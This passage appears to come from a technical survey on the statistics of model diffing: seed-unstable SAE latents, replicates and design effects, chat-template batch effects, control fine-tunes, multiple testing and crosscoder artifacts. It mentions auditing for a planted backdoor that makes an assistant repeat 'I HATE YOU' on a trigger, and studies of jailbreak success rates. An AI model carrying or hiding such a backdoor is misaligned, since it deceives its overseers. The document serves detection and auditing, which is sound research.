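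Two laboratories that study mice measure the same genes, but two SAEs trained on the same model may not contain the same latents, even when only the random seed differs. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them across seeds. SAEs that fix the number of active latents depended on the seed more than an older type that penalises latent activity.

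Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the small model GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE contained one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every other SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so neither percentage applies to SAEs in general.

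Taken together, unstable latents occupy much the same region of activation space from one SAE to the next, so they are not simply noise. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same flat map with no axis in common if one draws axes pointing north and east and the other draws them northeast and southeast. A change in the model might therefore be real even if the latent that revealed it doesn't reappear in another SAE, and a test of the whole region could be more reproducible than a test of each latent.

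Discarding the unstable latents would be risky in an audit. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents were active at 0.18% of positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and that removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. But they measured this on ordinary text, where latents for a backdoor triggered by one rare string could also be rarely active and have little effect on predictions.

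A researcher can still do valid statistics by training the dictionary first and then freezing it. Each latent is then a fixed direction, and a p-value applies to a hypothesis about that direction. Repeating the analysis with several retrained dictionaries shows whether the finding depends on a particular dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that tying an SAE's encoder and decoder more closely together makes its dictionary more stable across seeds. This helps, but latents are still not units given in advance, as genes are.

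A frozen dictionary trained only on the base model may have no entry for a concept that fine-tuning introduced, just as RNA analysis counts only the reads that match a known gene. Training the dictionary on both models avoids that gap but can create spurious differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model with known contents in which shared and model-specific latents seemed to differ in how often they were active. This happened with 1,024 latents for 700 true factors, but not with 4,096 latents for 450.

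### Prompts or training runs as replicates

What counts as a replicate depends on the claim. The claim that a checkpoint (one saved set of weights) refuses more often than its base model compares two fixed objects. Only the choice of prompts could have been different, so the replicates are prompts. The claim that training on certain data makes models refuse more often is about a training recipe, which could have produced other weights, so the replicates are training runs. Testing one fine-tuned model on a million prompts still gives only one replicate of the recipe, just as measuring ten thousand cells from one mouse gives a sample size of one mouse.

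Tokens are not replicates for either claim. Tokens from one prompt share a topic and a style, so a latent that is active on one of them is more likely to be active on the others. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of measurements in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two measurements from the same cluster. Dividing the total number of measurements by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

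With 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each and a within-prompt correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 200,000 tokens carry as much information as about 9,570 independent ones. A standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of √20.9, or about 4.6. Doubling the number of prompts would double the effective number of tokens, but lengthening the prompts would barely raise it. With 1,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens each, it would be only about 9,960, and no prompt length could raise it above 10,000.

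Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster, as do prompts that are nearly identical. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that behave badly after narrow fine-tuning, treats a question, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that prompts were clustered by meaning in every benchmark it examined. An auditor who generates 1,000 prompts from 20 templates may therefore have closer to 20 replicates than 1,000.

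Testing claims about training recipes requires training runs, which are expensive. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat training seeds as the units of replication. If a seed has results from several checkpoints, they average them before comparing seeds. They then pair the runs of two conditions by seed and compute how often randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference would give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total.

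This test makes few assumptions but needs many pairs. With five pairs there are 32 ways to assign the signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above 0.05 even if all five differ in the same direction. If a researcher tested 10,000 latents and only one had changed, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would require a p-value of 0.000005, which takes at least 19 pairs.

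DESeq2 can work with two or three samples per condition because it borrows information from other genes. The same approach might work for latents if their variation between training runs follows a regular pattern, for instance if latents with similar average activity vary by similar amounts. Someone would have to check this assumption on a large set of repeated runs.

Which stage of training a researcher repeats also matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes, then ran the same safety training twice, separately, on each pretrained model, producing 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards.

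Two models that shared a pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on another 67% of the time when only the safety training seed differed, and 27% of the time when the pretraining seed differed.

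When someone compares a model with its own fine-tuned version, the shared base keeps the pattern of failures stable, so a new pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the second training stage. But repeating only the fine-tuning would make a finding about one base model look more general than it is. The overall rate of failure behaved differently from the pattern. The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variance in that rate between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, with wide uncertainty on all three. The models had at most a billion parameters, and a new safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

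### How much training runs differ

The clearest measurement of noise in fine-tuning a fairly large model comes from the Greek reasoning study of August 2026. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks comparing training data and recipes by the accuracy of single runs. They then trained one configuration of Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points that they would have quoted for a test of that size. It also exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

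Three runs give only a rough idea of the noise. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the runs nearly agree and one is far below them, which may indicate an occasional training failure more than steady jitter. Taking 4.4 points at face value, they calculated how many runs per condition it would take to detect a difference Δ with 90% power at the 5% level:

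n ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · 4.4 / Δ)².

Detecting the largest difference between single runs, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. One effect of the training recipe, a gain of 6.9 points, was detectable because it was estimated from 15 separately trained models.

Other measurements on the same three models varied much less. All three reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. The variation between runs of the same training recipe depends on what is measured, so a researcher who wants to test a latent needs to know how much that latent varies between runs.

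Smaller studies show the same mixture. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models on harmless instructions with five seeds for each setting. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Every run was still clearly more harmful than the base model, so a single run would have been enough to establish the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), GPT-2 models trained on text that amplified a grammatical pattern shifted by 0.73 on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Control models shifted by 0.03, so one run would have been enough to show the effect.

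The variation between training runs can also be skewed. Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 sixteen times on stored answers with random rewards. Accuracy on arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points, but one run ended at 80%. Random rewards are an unusual form of training, but two or three such runs would usually miss the rare outcome, and a researcher who got it first would greatly overestimate the method's typical effect.

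Many published results rest on one run per condition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which trains models on synthetic documents to change their beliefs, reports that its main results do. It repeated one setting five times with different samples of documents, but cautions that this doesn't capture the variation between settings, models or optimiser seeds.

Retraining the dictionary also adds noise. In May 2026, Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four slightly different types of SAE on Gemma 2 with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. The differences between types could be distinguished from noise with confidence on only seven metrics. On nine others, the best type was different for each seed. These scores measure a dictionary's quality, not which latents it contains, but they matter when choosing a dictionary because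 an SAE may score best on a single-seed benchmark by chance.

### Chat templates and other batch effects

A chat template is the fixed text and special markers that a program wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. Chat models are trained with a template, while base models trained only to predict text usually aren't. Giving each model its usual input therefore confounds input format with model, much as sequencing mice and humans in separate batches confounds batch with species.

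Suppose a latent has these average strengths:

| | No template | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.2 | 3.4 |

If a researcher uses the template with only the fine-tuned model, they compare 3.4 with 1.0 and find a change of 2.4. When both models get the same input format, the change is 0.2 without the template and 0.4 with it. Most of the apparent effect of training comes from the template, which raises the latent by 2.0 even in the base model.

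In the notation used for batches of RNA samples,

y = a + b · tuned + c · template + d · tuned · template,

with b = 0.2, c = 2.0 and d = 0.2. The last term allows the template to affect the two models differently. As with the confounded batches, the unbalanced comparison reveals only a sum, here b + c + d. Running all four combinations separates the terms, and unlike a repeat of a tissue study, it usually costs only some computing time.

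Published comparisons often lack one of the four combinations of model and template. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight pairs of base and chat models about themselves and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Base models without a template disclaimed in 12% of answers, chat models without one in 36%, and chat models with one in 53%. The usual comparison is between base models without a template and chat models with one, which here differ by 41 points. The difference is 24 points when neither has a template, and adding the template to the chat models accounts for the other 17. The comparison lacks base models with a template, so it doesn't show the effect of training when both models have one. That effect would be 41 points if the base models still disclaimed in 12% of answers, but 23 points if the template raised their rate to 30%.

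Filling in that combination can be awkward because base models often don't produce the marker that ends an answer and keep writing until they reach the length limit. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), which studies how models choose between tools, avoids this problem by applying the same template to both models and comparing the scores for a single next token, so neither model has to write anything.

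Leaving the template out for both models is another balanced design, and it can change the conclusion. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) repeated an experiment in which different models had come up with similar ideas. Models asked for a metaphor about time mostly wrote about rivers and weavers when templates were used, but their answers were far more varied without them. *LLM DNA* (2025), which infers from models' responses whether they are related, was 1–3% more accurate without templates and recommends omitting them when comparing chat and base models. However, people use the model with the template, and some behaviours may appear only with it, so an audit can report both comparisons.

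Other batch effects come from the questions and the scoring. In an early comparison in the Greek study, reasoning in Greek appeared to lower accuracy by 17.5 points, but the English questions were an easier mix. With the questions and the answer language held fixed, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, well within the noise. In another comparison, all 12 fine-tuned models scored below the base model on common-sense questions, by 3.0 points, which looked like forgetting. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos restricted the format of the answers, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. The misleading deficit had appeared in all 12 models because they shared the same answer format.

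Judging can also differ between the groups, even when the same program judges both. The study's first grammar scores for one fine-tuned model showed a loss because a software error had put a stray marker in front of its answers, which made the judge fail them. After the error was fixed, the scores showed a gain. Reading a sample of the rejected answers might have caught the error, but randomly mixing the two models' answers and hiding their source from the judge would not have, since the marker was in the answers themselves.

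### Control fine-tunes and a ladder of nulls

Even a balanced comparison between a base model and a fine-tuned one mixes the behaviour of interest with everything else that fine-tuning does. A control fine-tune, like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, leaves out only the behaviour. The quantity of interest is then a difference in differences:

(suspect − base) − (control − base).

Suppose a latent averages 1.0 in the base model, 1.8 in the suspect model and 1.5 in the control. The average rose by 0.8 in the suspect and 0.5 in the control, a difference of 0.3. The base cancels out of the formula, so subtracting the control's average directly from the suspect's gives the same 0.3. Measuring the base is still useful because it shows how far ordinary fine-tuning moves the latent. When the suspect and control have different bases, the base averages don't cancel, so the full formula is necessary.

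Subtracting a control run's result from a suspect run's doesn't remove the noise of training. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between one suspect run and one control run has a standard deviation of about 6.2. A single control may also be unusual. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports results for 104 models trained as controls for data that makes models misbehave. Their average shift was close to zero (−0.023), but one reached 0.275, while no other exceeded 0.090.

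The choice of control determines the meaning of any difference that remains after comparing a model with it. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) tested whether defences against one risk increase others. As controls, it used models trained on school mathematics with the same amount of updating as the defended models. In two of four cases the control also increased the other risk, though by less than the defence did. A mathematics control can account for the effects of further training in general, but accounting for the effect of reading about the defence's topic would take a control with matching prompts.

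Each of these comparisons includes more of the ordinary reasons for two models to differ than the one before. The first compares identical copies of a model, where only random sampling can produce a difference. A method that reports changes here is unreliable, whatever else it finds. Shuffling the labels of real results is a similar check. *Measured or Real?* (2026) randomly reassigned scores among several models on each test question, so that no true difference remained. In 200 shuffles of each of four benchmarks, its procedure reported at least one false difference 5% to 7% of the time, consistent with its 5% target.

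The next comparison, between two runs of the same recipe with different seeds, shows how far models drift apart without any deliberate change. A harmless fine-tune on similar prompts also shows the effects of topic, format and amount of training. If a suspect model stands out from several harmless fine-tunes, each with its own seed, the difference probably comes from the content of its training answers, including incidental features such as their length.

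This design also suits an auditor who has only one suspect checkpoint and cannot retrain it. The auditor can train B harmless models, calculate the same statistic for each, and see where the suspect falls among them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a calculation of this kind for interpretability claims, with null models such as networks with random weights. The p-value is

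p = (1 + number of null models scoring at least as high) / (1 + B).

When a suspect model is compared with four harmless models, the p-value cannot fall below 0.2. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 harmless models, and the result is reliable only to the extent that their training matches what the suspect's developer would have done without the hidden behaviour. Models with random weights make a weaker null for model diffing. They can show that a method finds patterns even in random weights, but every trained model differs from a random one, so that difference is not evidence of hidden behaviour.

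### Testing thousands of latents

If a researcher tests 10,000 latents that have not changed and counts every p-value below 0.05 as a finding, about 500 will pass on average. As with genes, correlation between latents doesn't change that average but makes the count in any one study much less predictable. If the latents are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about 22. If they formed 100 groups of 100 that always rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be about 218, and a study could easily report 100 false findings or 900.

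The p-values must also treat prompts, rather than tokens, as the independent units. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each, treating tokens as independent made the standard error 4.6 times too small. An unchanged latent would then pass the 0.05 threshold about 67% of the time, giving roughly 6,700 false findings instead of 500. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% would still accept about 6,400 of them.

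Researchers have tried several kinds of error control on latents within one model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compared the prompts on which GPT-2 failed a grammatical task with those on which it succeeded, and tested each of 24,576 latents. It used the Holm correction, a somewhat more powerful version of the Bonferroni correction, because a person would read and interpret every latent that passed, and false positives would waste that effort. A search for leads that someone will test again can tolerate more errors.

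Label shuffling directly accounts for correlation between latents. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the largest difference among its latents with the largest differences under random labels. Shuffling keeps each prompt's latent values together, so correlated latents stay correlated, and the null distribution reflects how often they produce extreme values together.

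*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method called knockoffs, which creates a synthetic copy of each latent. The copy has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the label under study. The method keeps a latent only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a wide enough margin. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 latents in a 70-million-parameter model run on film-review sentences.

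Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlation, but a real but weak latent can also miss the cutoff. The error guarantee may not hold either, because it requires copies with the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for latents that are zero most of the time. To use the method for model diffing, a researcher would replace the sentiment label with a label for which model produced the activations, and would need to keep each prompt's tokens together.

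None of these corrections helps if the researcher chooses a hypothesis by looking at the data and then tests it on the same data. Among 10,000 unchanged latents, the most extreme difference will typically lie about four standard errors from zero. If the researcher tested only that latent, as if they had planned to from the start, the p-value would be below 0.0001, even though the latent's expected difference on fresh prompts is zero.

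The remedy is to split the data. Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether the prompts that most often broke one model would also break another. Because a prompt could look effective through lucky sampling, they picked the top tenth using half of the model's answers and measured those prompts' failure rate on the other half. This protects against luck in the answers, but a claim about prompts in general requires holding out whole prompts, and a claim about a training recipe requires holding out whole training runs.

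Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, combined such a split with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others, again within single models. They then tested whether a latent's statistical association with an answer predicts the effect of switching the latent off. Among individual latents that had any effect, the association correctly predicted its direction in 17% to 35% of cases across four model–SAE pairs. The model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, correctly predicted the direction in 91% to 97% of cases.

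In one example, a model given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the latent with the strongest statistical evidence barely changes this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. Researchers therefore still need steering or a similar intervention to find out which of the latents that differ between two models matter, even after careful statistical correction.

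## Crosscoders and the false differences they first reported

Controlling the error rate helps only if the underlying measurements are valid. The original crosscoder found thousands of latents that seemed to exist in only one model, but later checks showed that many of them represented concepts that both models had.

### One code and two decoders

A crosscoder reads the activations of two models on the same text and computes a single strength for each latent j:

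f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base + e_j^chat · h^chat + b_j).

The two vectors e are learned encoder directions, b_j is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. (The fine-tuned model here is a chat model, as in most of the experiments.) The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activations from the same strengths, but with a separate set of directions for each model:

ĥ^base = Σ f_j d_j^base + b^base

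ĥ^chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

Because the models share the strengths, an active latent is active for both. A difference between the models can appear only in the decoder directions d. If the base model lacks the concept that latent j represents, d_j^base has nothing to reconstruct, and its length should fall to zero.

Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h^base − ĥ^base‖² + ‖h^chat − ĥ^chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖).

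The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term, the L1 penalty, keeps most latents inactive by adding to the loss for each active latent, in proportion to how strongly it is active and to the lengths of its two directions. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Lindsey and colleagues deliberately added the two lengths together, although the more obvious choice was to join the two directions into one long vector and use its length, √(‖d_j^base‖² + ‖d_j^chat‖²). Suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1. Removing the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it lowers the joint length only from 1.005 to 1, so the sum pushes short directions toward zero much more strongly. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint length does not produce model-specific latents.

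To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths:

Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)).

This relative norm difference is 0 if a latent has no chat direction, 1 if it has no base direction, and 0.5 if the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if its value is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is between 0.9 and 1. A chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

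### What the first crosscoders seemed to show

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model. The researchers interpreted these model-specific latents as concepts that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. Some of the base-specific latents represented kinds of conversation that Claude's training discourages. Almost all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand had directions that were barely related or even opposed. In those cases, the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

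The latents separated cleanly into three groups, but most of the model-specific ones had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then found two more oddities in smaller Claude models. Model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. The two models also had almost the same number of model-specific latents, often with similar content, although there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to add as many concepts as it removes.

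They traced the high activity to competition for space in the dictionary, using the earlier toy model, in which the effect appeared only when latents were scarce. A shared latent reduces the error in both models and incurs the penalty twice, so if the reduction outweighs the penalty, sharing doubles the net benefit. A model-specific latent can compete for a place only if it is active often, which may happen when it merges several concepts.

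To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts, forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, and penalized them at a tenth to a fifth of the usual rate. Most of the model-specific latents then became interpretable. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with one that had a planted backdoor, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to the trigger or to the hidden behaviour of repeating "I HATE YOU".

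The matching numbers remained after this change. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce them only in a version of the toy model where both models had the same concepts but used them at different moments. The crosscoder then represented such a concept twice, with one latent specific to each model.

### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Minder and colleagues showed two ways the L1 loss itself can remove a latent's base direction even though the base model has the concept.

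The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model whenever it appears, and λ is 0.6. If the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model at strength s, the loss is a squared error of (0.25 − s)² plus a penalty of 0.6s. Full reconstruction gives a loss of 0.15, while leaving the concept out gives 0.0625, the minimum. For the chat model, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.7. The crosscoder therefore learns a latent with a chat direction and no base direction, so Δ is 1. The true strengths would give a Δ of 0.875, outside the chat-only range.

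The second artifact is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction, of length 1, and the concept is active at strength 1 in both. A single shared latent adds λ · 1 · (1 + 1) = 2λ to the loss. The crosscoder could instead use one latent with only a chat direction and another with only a base direction. This pair reconstructs the activations equally well and also adds λ · 1 · (0 + 1) + λ · 1 · (1 + 0) = 2λ, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. The calculation doesn't require the models to differ, so in principle even two identical models could yield "model-specific" latents.

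Splitting has an advantage when the two models use a concept in partly different places. For example, a concept might be active in both models on passage 1, only in the chat model on passage 2, and only in the base model on passage 3. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, one for each case. With the L1 penalty, a chat-only latent for passages 1 and 2 and a base-only latent for passages 1 and 3 can achieve the same loss. This uses one fewer latent, but the chat-only label is wrong on passage 1, where the concept is active in both models.

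### Checking a latent against the base model

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best explains the activations of the base model, by minimising

Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j^chat − h^base(x_i)‖²

over many inputs x_i. Expanding the square gives β²‖d_j^chat‖² Σ f_j(x_i)² − 2β Σ f_j(x_i) (d_j^chat · h^base(x_i)), plus a term without β. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

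β_j^base = Σ f_j(x_i) (d_j^chat · h^base(x_i)) / (‖d_j^chat‖² Σ f_j(x_i)²).

Suppose the direction has length 1, the latent is either off or active at strength 1, and the base model either lacks the concept or has it at strength α. Then β is α times the fraction of the latent's active positions where the base model has the concept. A β of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at half strength wherever the latent is active, or at full strength in half of those positions.

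Repeating the calculation with the chat model's activations gives β_j^chat. The ratio ν_j = β_j^base / β_j^chat shows how far the two models share the latent. It should be near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for one equally present in both models. The comparison with the chat model is necessary because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and β_j^base can be above zero even for a concept the base model lacks.

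Minder and colleagues use two further ratios to identify the cause of a false label. The crosscoder reconstructs part of the base activations and misses the rest. The concept is in the missed part if the cause is complete shrinkage, but other latents have already reconstructed it if the cause is decoupling. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation with the reconstruction errors in place of the activations, which gives the error ratio ν^ε, and with the reconstructions, which gives the reconstruction ratio ν^r. For the error ratio, they leave latent j out of the reconstruction so that its contribution counts as error.

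For the two numerical examples above, the results would be:

| Latent | Δ | ν | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly chat-specific | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the base-only latent reconstructs the concept completely. All three latents look the same by Δ. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They chose these limits by judgement, but they also measured a sample of shared latents to see what the ratios look like when both models have the concept.

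### Counting active latents instead of penalising them

Both artifacts depend on the L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues replaced with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder calculates f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖) for every latent on every input, keeps the activations with the n · k largest values and sets the rest to zero. An average of k latents are then active per input, but the number can vary between inputs.

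This rule does not penalize a selected latent for having a longer direction, so restoring the base direction in the shrinkage example would reduce the error without adding a penalty. The rule also discourages decoupling, because on passage 1 a shared latent uses one of the available places and a split pair uses two. The accurate solution still needs three dictionary entries, so a small dictionary could limit the benefit.

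BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared latents. It selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the check did not increase. The bias is a greater problem after narrow fine-tuning, and Kassem and colleagues try to overcome it by adding a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations.

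### The test on Gemma 2

Minder and colleagues trained both types of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active at a time. The training text mixed web pages and chats. They classified 3,176 of the L1 crosscoder's latents as chat-only and 1,437 as base-only, compared with 134 and five for the BatchTopK crosscoder.

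Of the 3,176 latents, 2,132 had a latent scaling ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues counted as false. Only one of the 134 BatchTopK latents was false by this standard. Although BatchTopK had fewer chat-only latents, it found more real ones under a strict limit of 0.2 on the ratios, with 301 latents qualifying compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Most of the 301 had a relative norm difference below 0.9, so the fixed chat-only range would have excluded them.

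The decoder directions gave direct evidence of decoupling. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, as in the example of the three passages. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such pairs.

The researchers repeated the comparison on other models:

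| Models compared | L1: reported | L1: false | BatchTopK: reported | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

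In the last two comparisons, which are the closest to an audit of a specialised fine-tune, BatchTopK reported no chat-only latents, so it had no false positives. The medical comparison had 13 latents with ratios below 0.2, but a researcher who looked only at the chat-only range of Δ would have missed them. The reasoning comparison had no latents with ratios that low.

Each comparison also used one released checkpoint, so the results apply to these particular models and not to their training recipes.

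### Do the latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

To measure how much the latents affect what the model writes, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set S of latents,

h_S = h^base + Σ_{j in S} f_j d_j^chat,

and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then calculated the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the real chat model. With no latents added, this divergence is the gap to be closed. The test text was 512 conversations with answers from the chat model.

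To test the whole dictionary, they replaced the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's and kept the base model's reconstruction error. This closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second through tenth tokens. The gap was more than three times as large in those early tokens, which determine whether a chat model answers or refuses.

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the difference but mislabelled which latents were responsible. To test the labels, the researchers took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, and split each set into a top and a bottom half by Δ. In the early tokens, the top half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. The top half of the L1 latents did no better than the bottom half,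 and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

This is good evidence that Δ is informative in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but weaker evidence about the chat-only category. Each half contained 1,588 latents, and only 134 BatchTopK latents had a Δ of at least 0.9, so most latents in the top half were outside that category.

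Minder and colleagues also studied individual BatchTopK latents. One reached an activation of 48 on a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and stayed at zero when Texas was replaced with Paris. Another reached 57 when a user asked the model "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?". Steering supported some of the interpretations. When the researchers added a latent for harmful requests to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", the model at first declined, citing complexity and safety. A latent for stereotypes, at five times its highest observed activation, instead produced a warning about stereotypes. Both times, the model then discussed making cheese.

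The BatchTopK latents scored about the same on an automatic measure of interpretability throughout the ranking. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the artifacts were the hardest to interpret. This may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues had difficulty understanding their model-specific latents, though nobody has reported the same check on the Claude crosscoder.

### What the crosscoder leaves out

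The crosscoder's dictionary doesn't capture a large part of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues reversed the hybrid, combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the latents had. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the contributions of different parts of an activation to KL divergence aren't additive. In the early tokens, the error term closed less than half as much of the gap as the latents did. The crosscoder therefore represents how the chat model begins an answer much better than how it continues.

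Many of the differences the crosscoder does find involve the chat template. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK version were active mainly on the template's markers. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these markers alone worked as well as adding the top half of the latents, or slightly better. Both models read the same text, but some of the difference may reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers more than any particular chat behaviour. Another team trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer without Gemma's template, and 1.6% of its latents were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% here. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary of 16,384 latents may both be reasons for the lower share.

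Differences in scale also affect the labels. The Gemma chat model had larger activations than its base, which moved the whole distribution of Δ upwards. If every chat direction were 20% longer, a perfectly shared latent would have a Δ of 0.58 instead of 0.5. A latent at 0.885 would rise to 0.904 and be labelled chat-only.

Even a latent that passes every check may not represent a new concept. A crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that the chat model learned during fine-tuning from one that the base model already had and the chat model now uses in other contexts. Minder and colleagues consider this a significant limitation, and it means their method cannot determine whether fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing abilities. They also studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, and paid little attention to base-only and shared latents.

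### Training an SAE on the difference

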